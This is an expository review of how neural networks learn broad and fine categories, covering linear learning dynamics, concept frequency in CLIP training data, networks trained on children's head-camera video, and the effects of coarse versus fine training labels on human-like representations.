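| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Count | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
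| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary or salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

### How fast each mode grows

Let s be a mode's singular value and a the strength that the network has given the mode so far. Training starts from small random weights, so a begins close to zero. It then grows at the rate

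da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a comes from having two layers of weights: the change in each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so a mode that is weak in both layers hardly grows at first. The solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises steeply and levels off at s. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time falls roughly as 1/s.

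If we ignore the logarithm, the network takes √3, or about 1.7, times as long to learn the splits within pairs as to learn the animal-plant split. With a starting strength of 0.001, the half-way times are 1.49τ for the common mode, 2.15τ for the animal-plant mode and 3.45τ for the two within-pair modes, so the ratio is 1.6.

The order depends on the hidden layer. A network with a single layer of weights can learn the same table, but its growth rate lacks the factor a, so all its modes approach their final strength at the same pace.

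While the network has learned only some of the modes, it makes systematic mistakes. The next table shows what it would output if each stage finished before the next began. The last two columns show what happens when the network learns that canaries have a new property and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property change. The network extends the property to other items according to how similar their representations are to the canary's.

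| Modes learned so far | "Salmon flies" | New canary property, extended to salmon | Extended to oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animal or plant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The value 0.25 is the share of the four items that fly, and 0.50 is the share of the animals that do. In practice the stages overlap, and the score for "salmon flies" peaks at about 0.38 with a starting strength of 0.001. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They also note that young children extend a new fact like "warm-blooded" to distantly related things, while older children extend it only to closer ones. The effect of the same lesson about canaries therefore depends on which distinctions the network already makes.

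The result extends beyond four items. Saxe and colleagues generated items at the ends of an evolutionary tree, with each property passing down the branches and occasionally mutating. They calculated that broader splits in such data always have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns the broader splits before the finer ones.

### Broad categories and basic ones

In coarse-to-fine learning, "animal" is learned before "bird", but people most readily name things at the basic level, which includes "bird". Saxe and colleagues reply that the basic-level advantage mostly shows up in naming tasks at older ages, while the coarse-to-fine order describes infants who can't yet speak. This only partly answers the objection, because people in experiments with artificial categories often learn the basic level first even when all the names are equally frequent.

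The theory can produce a basic-level advantage if the data have a different structure, in which basic categories differ so much that their similarity is negative. This means that having the properties of one category makes the properties of another less likely than average. A split is strong when the items on each side are alike and the two sides differ, so this structure strengthens the basic level and weakens the broader one. The theory does not settle whether the world has this structure; that is an empirical question. How often people use each name could also contribute. If photo captions usually say "dog" rather than "animal" or "spaniel", a network that learns from captions gets most of its practice at the basic level.

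### Weak categories in small samples

The mode equation describes training time on a fixed table of facts. Given enough steps, the network learns every mode in the table. But a real training set is a noisy sample, and it may contain too little evidence of a weak mode for the network to learn it, no matter how long it trains.

In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) worked out when noise prevents a network from learning the true structure in its data. A student network learns from the outputs of a linear teacher network, with random noise added. The teacher has a few modes of known strength, and the noise has its own modes, which spread over a range of singular values. Unless a teacher mode is strong enough to stand out above this range, the direction the student learns has no relation to the true one.

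Consider a network with N inputs and N outputs, and measure a mode's strength s in units of the noise. If the number of examples P is at least N, the mode is detectable when

s·√(P/N) > 1

so the number of examples needed falls as 1/s². If the animal-plant split is √3 times as strong as the split between canary and salmon, it needs a third as many examples, although its advantage in training time is only about 1.7. With fewer examples than inputs, the threshold becomes s > (N/P)^(1/4), and the number needed falls as 1/s⁴, which makes the animal-plant split detectable with a ninth as many. The four-item table is much too small for these formulas to apply literally, but the scaling shows why a small sample can support broad categories and not narrow ones.

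Stronger modes are also recovered more accurately. When P equals N, the overlap between a true mode of strength s and the corresponding mode in the data is 1 − 1/s², where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap is 0.89 at strength 3 but only 0.31 at strength 1.2, so the network learns a barely detectable category in a badly distorted form.

Since the student learns strong modes first, its error on new inputs falls at first. Later it starts to learn the modes of the noise, and the error rises again. Stopping training early avoids most of this increase, but the student then misses any real mode weaker than the noise. Lampinen and Ganguli found that a task too weak to learn alone became learnable when the student trained at the same time on a stronger task that relied on similar input features. A poorly matched second task could instead interfere with learning.

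Saxe and colleagues derived a similar threshold for a single category hidden among many items. Suppose a category has K_o items and K_f typical properties, in a collection of N_o items and N_f properties. Each typical property occurs with probability p in members of the category, and every other combination of item and property occurs with probability q. They define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × K_o·K_f/√(N_o·N_f)

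If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. When p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor is 1. In a collection of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties then has a coherence of 1.26, which is above the threshold. With 30 items, its coherence would be 0.95, which is below it. If the number of items in the collection grows fourfold and the category keeps the same share of them, its coherence doubles, so the network can learn some categories from a large collection that it could not learn from a smaller one with the same mix of items.

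### How often a concept occurs in the data

Some concepts appear far more often than others in large collections of web images, so researchers can compare rare and common concepts within one network. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, using five collections ranging from 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They counted an image towards a concept only if both the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model found it in the picture.

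They then tested 24 image generators and 10 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes. Its accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 images adds five percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about five more. The image generators showed a similar trend.

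Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts merely because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They used a CLIP model trained on a collection of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to the test images had been removed. Its accuracy was lower, but it still did better on common concepts. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts.

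More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare in every collection. The team built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models. Many of these rare concepts are also narrow, and a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is from a car. The controls did not remove this difference in difficulty, so it probably accounts for some of the frequency trend.

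Later work has mostly confirmed the trend. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that how often each of two objects appears in the pretraining data predicts how well CLIP handles pictures containing both, across model sizes and amounts of training data. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) found that CLIP models generally do better on groups of concepts that captions mention more often, so being visible in the pictures isn't enough if captions rarely name the concept.

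These comparisons are correlations, but *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) changed the frequencies directly. It trained a model on the same 400 million images as the standard model, but with rare concepts shown more often and half as many samples seen in total. The new model did better on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones. Accuracy on a concept therefore depends partly on its share of the training steps, which developers can change without collecting new images. Some frequent classes still had low accuracy, so frequency is not the only factor.

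### What networks learn from a child's view

Children learn everyday categories from far fewer scenes than a web image collection contains. Several groups have therefore trained networks on SAYCam, head-camera recordings from three children between about 6 and 31 months old. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) showed that networks could learn useful visual categories from these videos without labels.

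Orhan and Lake (2023) extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. Their main method, DINO, trains a network to represent altered views of the same picture similarly. They used labels only after training, to test the frozen representation on nine tasks, and compared the results with those of the same kind of network trained on ImageNet.

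To teach a network to link words with what they name, Vong and colleagues (2024) paired video frames from child S with transcripts of what adults were saying at the time. Nobody labelled the frames for training, but the adults' words already reflected human categories. In the test, the network received a word and had to pick the matching frame from four. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, transcribed the recordings of all three children automatically and repeated the experiment with each child's data.

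| Experiment | Training data | Human input in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Lake | 194 hours, child S | None | 69.7% of the ImageNet-trained network's performance |
| Orhan and Lake | 472 hours, all three children | None | 70.2% of that performance |
| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours, child S | Speech, transcribed by hand | 61.6% correct on 22 categories |
| Vong and Lake | Same videos | Speech, transcribed by software | 56.9% correct on the same 22 |
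| Vong and Lake | About 3.5 times as much data, child S | Speech, transcribed by software | 63.2% correct on the same 22 |
| Vong and Lake | Each child separately | Speech, transcribed by software | 43% to 51% correct on 41 categories |

Orhan and Lake's networks learned broad categories without any labels. When the researchers plotted the average representation of each ImageNet class, classes of dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing tended to form separate clusters. This fits the coarse-to-fine pattern, but the researchers judged the plot by eye and did not compare it with people's similarity judgments. The word tests used everyday categories such as ball, banana and kitchen, many of them basic-level. Guessing would give 25% in all of these tests.

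More hours from the same kind of recording helped little. Training on video from all three children instead of one child more than doubled the data but raised the relative score by only half a point. A network trained on 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips reached 74.5%, compared with 65.6% for one trained on 200 hours of adults' head-camera video. This suggests that diversity helps, but the standard errors across tasks were about seven points. In the word experiments, the extra videos showed the same home and similar objects. The test may also limit the scores, because a CLIP model trained on web images reached only 66.7%. Vong and Lake suspect that child A's model did worst because the parents often talked to each other about things the camera did not show.

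The child-trained networks also depended more on backgrounds than the network trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so the cause may be seeing objects against too few backgrounds. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reports that the model of Vong and colleagues came close to CLIP on the child's own recordings but did relatively poorly on objects against a white background. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) found that a model trained on SAYCam generalised very poorly to Ego4D, a collection of adults' head-camera videos. SAYCam comes from three children in four homes, while Ego4D comes from 923 people at 74 sites, and adults see the world from higher up.

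Newer projects use larger sets of recordings or make fuller use of existing ones. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trained models on BabyView, 863 hours of infants' head-camera video. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on video learned more accurate and robust object representations than models trained on still frames from the same recordings. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites evidence that presenting an infant's experiences in their original order also helps.

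All of this is still much less experience than a child gets. Orhan and Lake estimate that the SAYCam videos amount to about 40 days of waking life, roughly a hundredth of what they would need for a realistic comparison. Children also touch things and choose where to look. The results show that current methods can extract many everyday categories from a small, repetitive sample, but they don't show that children learn the same way.

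### Where the linear theory stops applying

Real networks often follow the predicted order, at least early in training. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tracked four image classifiers of different designs and found that they learned relations between broad categories before relations between narrower ones. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also found that an ImageNet classifier first separated broad groups such as animals.

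In image classifiers, this order must come largely from similarities between the photographs, which Saxe and colleagues left out to make their equations solvable. The worked example can't fully explain it, because each ImageNet photograph has a single label and the labels share no properties. Training on such labels is like keeping only the last four columns of the property table, where every item has one property of its own. All four singular values are then 1, so no split is learned first.

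The end of training differs too. In the linear network, canary and salmon remain closer to each other than to oak, because they still share a property. *Hypernym Bias* reports that the last phase of training removes the broad categories from the classifiers' features, as the average representations of the classes move towards equal distances from one another. Longer training can thus improve the separation of 1,000 labels while weakening the hierarchy that people recognise. (Training on coarse labels changes which distinctions the loss rewards in the first place.)

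Networks trained on text get a hierarchy from a different source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proves that the tendency of related words to occur near each other can by itself produce a coarse-to-fine arrangement. In its example, one of the strongest directions in the word representation separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in simple word vectors and in Gemma 2B, a small language model. The pattern concerns how strong each direction is rather than when a network learns it, but a word representation with few dimensions keeps only the strongest directions and so loses the finest distinctions.

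The theory also assumes small initial weights. Saxe and colleagues showed that two linear networks starting from small random weights end up with nearly identical similarity tables, even though their individual units differ. With large initial weights, two networks can give the same answers but have different similarity tables. A low RSA score between such networks would therefore reflect their initial weights, not what they had learned about the items.

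Lampinen and Ganguli saw the same step-by-step learning followed by overfitting in small nonlinear networks. Overfitting began earlier than in linear networks, probably because noise can attach to strong modes the network has already learned. Mathematicians have proved much less about deeper nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of stepwise learning in such networks relied on their equivalence to linear ones. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), there is still no proof that covers all of training, especially in deeper networks.

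Even in linear networks, the order of learning depends on the training method. The mode equation assumes gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, a newer method that evens out the sizes of the changes in different directions. A network trained with this version does not learn the modes one at a time from strongest to weakest, and it can learn rare patterns faster and at a more even pace.

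## What coarse and fine labels do to a representation

The training loss does not reward a network for representing Dalmatians and poodles as similar if they have separate labels, or for keeping them apart if both are labelled "dog". Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, tested which kind of label leads to a more human-like representation. They trained an image classifier on the 308 basic-level categories of ImageNet and compared it with the standard version of the same network, trained on the original 1,000 labels, which they treated as subordinate categories.

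For the human side they used the similarity ratings that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths had collected earlier. The similarities in the basic-level network correlated with the ratings at about 0.75, and those in the subordinate network at about 0.62. (The paper gives the squares of these figures, 0.57 and 0.38, which are the shares of the variation in the ratings that each network explains.)

The basic-level network put the dog breeds into one tight cluster, while the subordinate network spread them across several. The basic-level network also separated natural from artificial things, although none of its labels marked that distinction. Dogs formed a third main branch because ImageNet has so many pictures of them.

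Peterson and colleagues also simulated a word-learning experiment. People who see one Dalmatian called a "dax" often apply the word to other dogs, but less often after seeing three. In the simulation, the chance of extending a word fell with distance from the known examples, and fell faster when there were more of them. The basic-level network reproduced the human pattern, but the subordinate network hardly extended the word beyond Dalmatians.

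This comparison covered only two networks, which may have differed in more than their labels. The researchers trained the basic-level network themselves but used a subordinate network that was already trained. A different network, trained only on the 1,000 subordinate labels, had earlier matched the same ratings about as well as the basic-level network did here. Coarser labels seem to have helped this network design, but other designs may not need them as much.

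### Eight classes against a thousand

Mehta and Bonner repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks and much coarser labels. To make the labels, they passed all 1.26 million images through an existing network, the source network, and applied principal component analysis to its representations. This analysis finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

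They cut the images at the median of the first direction, which gave two classes of equal size. A cut at the median of the next direction gave four classes, and six cuts gave 64. An image's class records whether it falls above or below each median, such as "above, below, above". Every cut halves the whole collection, but the classes can still differ in size. With CLIP as the source, the eight classes from three cuts had between about 94,000 and 221,000 images each. CLIP's first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Its second ran from big cats to fruit on branches, so not every class has an everyday name.

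Mehta and Bonner took only the labels from the source network and trained new networks on them from random weights. Most had a simple design modelled on AlexNet, an early image classifier. The images, training settings and design stayed the same, apart from the number of outputs. They trained three of these networks for each set of labels, with different starting weights, and trained 1,000-class networks in the same way for comparison. They also trained one network for each set of labels in each of three newer designs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer).

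They used RSA to compare the networks with brain scans of eight people viewing photographs of natural scenes and electrode recordings from two macaques viewing pictures of objects. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the brain data at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. This result is in tension with the contravariance principle, which implies that harder tasks should lead to more brain-like solutions. Training made little difference in the early visual areas, and an untrained network best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex.

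The advantage was larger for human similarity judgments. In one comparison on 380 THINGS concepts, a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes had an RSA score of 0.576, against 0.392 for the 1,000-class network. Coarse training also beat every ready-made model that Mehta and Bonner tried, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large model trained without labels. They did not test its lead over the ready-made models statistically, and those models had different training data and methods. The advantage over the 1,000-class networks held in all three newer designs, but the vision transformers had completed only 20 of 90 scheduled training passes, so their result might change with more training.

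Mehta and Bonner also scored each concept separately, by how well its dissimilarities to all the others matched the human ones. The eight-class network scored higher on 82% of the 1,854 concepts, and its average score was higher in every broad group, from animals to tools.

Mehta and Bonner trained networks on ten images from each ImageNet category, about 1% of the collection. Surprisingly, with coarse labels, these networks matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on all the images. They also had a twentieth of the training steps, since they made 100 passes over 10,000 images, while the 1,000-class network made 20 passes over about a million.

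But making the labels took far more data. The cuts used all of ImageNet, and CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images. The experiment shows that a network needs few examples to learn a good arrangement once someone has chosen suitable broad categories, though finding those categories may take many more.

### Whose knowledge the coarse labels carry

A label from eight classes carries very little information, but the choice of boundaries between the classes can draw on a great deal of knowledge. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its broad divisions could reflect human ones. The human-like arrangement of the coarse-trained networks would then come from the captions. Mehta and Bonner's other sets of labels help to test this.

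| Source of the coarse labels | Human input behind them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | Above the 1,000-class network on THINGS from 2 classes |
| AlexNet, or a vision transformer | Category labels | Above it on THINGS from 2 classes |
| DINOv3 | No labels or captions | Above it on THINGS from 8 classes |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns | The hierarchy itself | Above it on THINGS from 10 classes |
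| Three handcrafted distinctions | Direct judgments | Broadly similar to the CLIP-derived labels |
| Raw pixels | None | Below an untrained network in the brain tests |

The handcrafted distinctions were natural versus manufactured, small versus large, and indoor versus outdoor. The researchers used a language model to propose labels for each ImageNet category, then corrected them. Results with these labels and the WordNet labels show that the effect does not depend on a pretrained source network. They can't show that the effect is independent of human knowledge, because people supplied the categories directly.

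DINOv3 is the better test of whether captions are necessary, because its labels were made without captions or category names. These labels worked, although two or four classes were too few to give a clear advantage. Captions are therefore not necessary, but the labels still came from a network that had already learned a lot about images.

The pixel labels show that coarseness alone is not enough. To make them, Mehta and Bonner shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and applied the same median cuts directly to the pixel values, which grouped images by properties such as brightness and contrast. The WordNet results are also evidence against any special role for the number eight. With those labels, the match improved as the number of classes grew, and it took 57 classes to exceed the 1,000-class network in the human brain data. The placement of the boundaries between classes seems to matter at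 least as much as the number of classes.

Mehta and Bonner checked whether easier tasks simply produce better networks. Networks learned the labels from some sources much more accurately than those from others, but their agreement with people was similar, which counts against this explanation. The researchers also checked whether coarse training gives the same representation as 1,000-class training with the detail removed, by reducing both representations to their few strongest directions. If detail had been the only difference, the scores would then have been the same. The coarse-trained network scored higher when three or more directions were kept, so its broad arrangement was also different.

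### How much of the score comes from broad clusters

The THINGS test favours coarse training in two ways. Its concepts are basic-level, so a network can score just as well without telling dog breeds apart. RSA also gives more weight to broad divisions when the objects span many categories. The 82% figure has the same limitation, because most of the comparisons behind each concept's score are with objects of other kinds.

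*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* shows how much RSA can miss. It compares networks trained on ImageNet labels with networks trained without labels to recognise altered views of the same image. Both kinds had RSA scores of about 0.4 on THINGS. The researchers' matching procedure then paired up the objects using only the distances between them, not their names.

For most of the label-trained networks, the best solutions from 500 attempts per network paired about 10% of the 1,854 objects correctly. No label-free network exceeded 1.46%. The best CLIP model reached 26.2%, although CLIP models as a group scored only about 0.5 on RSA. The label-free networks did somewhat better when the procedure only had to find the right broad category. Those trained on altered views reached about 25%, compared with about 15% by chance and more than 40% for most of the label-trained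 networks.

Two networks can thus have the same RSA score even if only one of them places individual objects much as people do. The same matching test on Mehta and Bonner's networks would show whether eight-class training puts a sparrow close to the right birds or only among the animals. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading of the networks' scores is that coarse training improves how they arrange broad categories.

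Closer agreement with people on coarse similarity judgments is still a useful improvement. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how easily people could understand the features of several vision models. Interpretability correlated strongly with this agreement, but not significantly with how much the models relied on the same parts of an image as people do.

### Why fine labels teach rare features

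Developers often train a network on one task and reuse its representation for another, which is called transfer. Fine labels usually work better for transfer, even when the new task needs only broad categories. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) used a proof in a simplified model of images to show why this can happen.

In the running example, the two broad classes are dogs and cats, each with k breeds. All dogs share a common feature, such as ear shape, and each breed has a rare feature, such as its coat. Mathematically, the features are perpendicular vectors of equal length, so a coat is no harder to detect than an ear. A typical image consists of small patches, some showing the common feature, about as many showing the rare one, and the rest containing noise. A hard image, such as a close-up of fur, lacks the common feature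 and contains faint traces of the other species' common feature and one patch of strong noise.

The network has one hidden layer and starts from random weights. By chance, a few of its units respond to each feature, and Hong and colleagues proved that these units remain the detectors for that feature throughout training. At the start, the detectors for ears and coats are about equally strong.

Suppose the labels are just "dog" and "cat". Every image of a dog strengthens the dog-ear detectors, but only one image in k strengthens the detectors for a particular coat, so the ear detectors grow about k times as fast. Soon they classify almost every training image correctly by themselves, which brings the loss close to zero, and the weights almost stop changing. The coat detectors end up about 1/k as strong as the ear detectors. More images of the same kind do not help, because they show ears too.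 The proof holds even when every training step uses a fresh batch of images. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, by contrast, some error remains until the network has learned the weak modes as well.

Now suppose each breed has its own label. Within the class "poodle", the poodle coat appears as often as the dog ears, so both sets of detectors grow at about the same speed. The network decides between dog and cat by taking the breed with the highest score.

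An invented example with ten breeds shows the effect on a hard image. In this example, a fully trained detector has a strength of 1 and there is no noise. The image is a close-up of a dog's coat, with cat ears at a fifth of their normal strength.

| Training labels | Score for dog | Score for cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 0.1 | 0.2 | Cat |
| Breeds | 1.0 | 0.2 | Dog |

Hong and colleagues proved that, with coarse labels, the chance of error on hard images stays well above zero for any practical length of training. With fine labels, the chance of error approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, provided there are not too many breeds. Both kinds of label give almost no errors on typical images. The training set in the proof contains no hard images, which the researchers acknowledge exaggerates the effect.

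For an earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), Hong, Cui and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as the usual ImageNet, with labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy. They then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 categories.

| Labels in the first stage | Accuracy on the 1,000 categories |
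|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| Usual ImageNet only | 77.91% |

With 519 labels or fewer, the tenfold increase in images brought no benefit over ordinary training. However, only the first three rows test the theory, which is about first-stage labels that are finer than those of the final task. In the next three rows, the network had to learn many distinctions that were missing from its first-stage labels, so lower accuracy is less surprising.

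A second experiment came closer to the theory. It used the same images in both stages, taken from iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things. The final task was to sort them into 11 broad groups. Finer biological labels in the first stage reduced the error up to roughly 1,000 labels, after which the error rose again. Giving every image its own label led to a very high error, probably because the network could then tell the classes apart only by trivial details.

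The divisions also had to be meaningful. Random fine labels gave the worst results. Clustering CLIP's representation within each of the 11 groups worked better than clustering it across the whole collection, which could produce clusters that cut across the groups.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, studied when fine labels stop helping. They trained small networks either on two broad classes or on the narrower classes inside them, then tested every network on the broad distinction. On handwritten Japanese characters, fine labels worked better with few training examples and coarse labels worked better with many. Across several datasets, fine labels tended to work better when the network had many weights per training example. When fine labels did worse, the networks trained on them also made more errors on their training examples, which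 suggests that the networks were too small to learn the extra distinctions well.

Whether fine labels helped also depended on how the broad classes were chosen. Separating animals from vehicles does not require telling cats from dogs, and in tests with a 30-unit network, fine labels never helped on a task of this kind. Pirovano and colleagues call this high boundary redundancy, because the boundaries between the narrow classes add little to the broad task. Fine labels consistently helped when the broad classes mixed unlike things, such as cats and trucks against dogs and cars, because a network can hardly solve that task without the finer distinctions.

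Differences between the studies may explain why their animal and vehicle result seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found the greatest benefit from a natural hierarchy. Hong and colleagues used much larger networks, and their theory predicts a benefit only on hard images. Random fine labels also differ from random broad ones, because randomly splitting the poodles gives the network no real distinction to learn, while a class that mixes cats and trucks still contains two real categories.

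### What survives inside a coarse class

Hong and colleagues' theory suggests that coarse training leaves rare features too weak to use, but Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found a case in which fine distinctions survived almost intact. They merged the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five merged labels.

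Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters, matching the original classes. After the network had learned all its training labels, these drew together into five. This late stage is called neural collapse, because images with the same label end up almost at a single point. But each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

To measure how much information remained, Yang and colleagues had a clustering program split each of the five groups in two without seeing the original labels. They used the ten new groups as labels to train a linear probe, which classified over 93% of new pictures correctly, about as many as a network trained on the ten true labels. However, the researchers told the program to look for two clusters in each group, and they chose the best assignment of class names to clusters afterwards.

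These merged classes differ from those in the theory of Hong and colleagues because aeroplanes and dogs share no obvious feature that would let the network ignore the difference between them. It has to learn to recognise both. Yang and colleagues proved that a small network can keep such groups apart under a shared label, but their proof likewise assumes that the groups have nothing in common.

The result was more mixed when Yang and colleagues trained the same design on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 natural groups. Buses, pickup trucks and trains remained separate from bicycles and motorcycles, although all five had the same label. But bicycles were mixed together with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. When the researchers merged the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes stayed much more distinct. Coarse training thus tends to remove distinctions between similar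 things, which are often the ones fine labels are meant to capture.

Fine structure survived in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in the older VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings.

The original classes also remained visible when the labels were too fine. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two. The representations first formed 10 clusters and later moved towards 20, but at the end the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes. The arrangement therefore depends on the images as well as the labels.

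### Arrangement and distinctions together

Mehta and Bonner measured how a network arranges its concepts, while Hong and colleagues measured how accurately it classifies. A small example shows why one set of labels can score better on the first measure and another on the second. Suppose a network places animals and tools B units either side of the centre along a broad direction. Dog and cat lie F units either side of the centre along a second direction, and hammer and saw do the same along a third. Each image also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The values below are invented.

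| Training labels | B | F | Dog to cat | Dog to hammer | Probe errors, dog or cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 27% |
| Fine | 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Almost none |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 2% |

In all three networks, a probe separates animals from tools almost perfectly. With fine labels, all the objects are equally far apart, so the distances don't reflect the broad categories. Neural collapse pushes a classifier towards this arrangement when its labels are equally common. The coarse network's distances have a rank correlation of about 0.83 with the human dissimilarities invented earlier for these four pictures, but the network often confuses dogs with cats. If the random variation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a probe could use the same small gap to tell them apart 99.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues seem to have found something similar, with little variation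 left around each class and a small but readable gap.

Some of Mehta and Bonner's brain results fit this account. Besides RSA, they fitted a linear map from each network's features to the human brain responses, which could weight the features differently than the network does. With this map, coarse training no longer had an advantage. Networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. The 1,000-class network apparently had features just as useful for predicting the brain responses, but weighted them differently.

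Training on both kinds of label might produce the third row of the example, which has both a human-like arrangement and usable fine distinctions. Peterson and colleagues tried this by tuning the last part of two pretrained networks on basic and subordinate labels at once, with equal weight. The network first trained on subordinate labels reached a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, the same as the network trained on basic labels alone. The network first trained on basic labels reached 0.64.

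The order of training may therefore matter. Mehta and Bonner suggest starting with coarse labels and adding finer ones later, since people need more than a handful of broad categories. This would resemble the coarse-to-fine order in which children learn. Peterson and colleagues report that a network Wang and Cottrell trained first on the basic-level categories and then on all 1,000 labels became more accurate than one without the first stage. But the 0.64 result suggests that fine labels added later can undo some of the human-like arrangement that coarse labels have produced.

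## Why hard tasks leave fewer solutions, and what easy cues do

Mehta and Bonner's broad labels gave a closer match to people than 1,000 narrow ones did, which is surprising if harder tasks lead to more human-like networks. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who study how artificial networks can explain the brain, argued for that link with what they named the contravariance principle. Fewer networks can solve a harder task, they argued, so any two solutions to it should be more alike. The principle suggests that if people and artificial networks both solve a hard task, such as recognising objects from any angle, they do it in similar ways.

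### Fewer solutions and more similar ones

Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every network that solves the first can also solve the second, so the networks that solve the harder task are a subset of those that solve the easier one. They compare sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background, which a much wider range of networks can do.

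Fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, objects that a few very different solutions vary more than many nearly identical ones. Suppose ten networks solve an easy task, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. Then 36 of the 45 possible pairs are alike. If a harder task rules out eight of the nine similar networks, the only remaining pair is unalike. Whether the principle holds therefore depends on which solutions a harder task rules out, and only an experiment or a proof about particular kinds of network can establish that.

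### When the units of two networks must match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. The simplest networks they consider are made of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The paper defines two kinds of agreement between networks at a given layer, both based on the units' sums before the ReLU. Weak alignment means that an affine map, which can stretch, rotate and shift the space, turns one network's sums into the other's without losing information. Strong alignment means that each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other with the same sum, apart from a constant factor. Suppose one network has two units with the sums x and y, and another has two with the sums x + y and x − y. The networks are weakly aligned because an affine map turns one pair into the other,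 but they are not strongly aligned because neither x + y nor x − y is a multiple of x or y.

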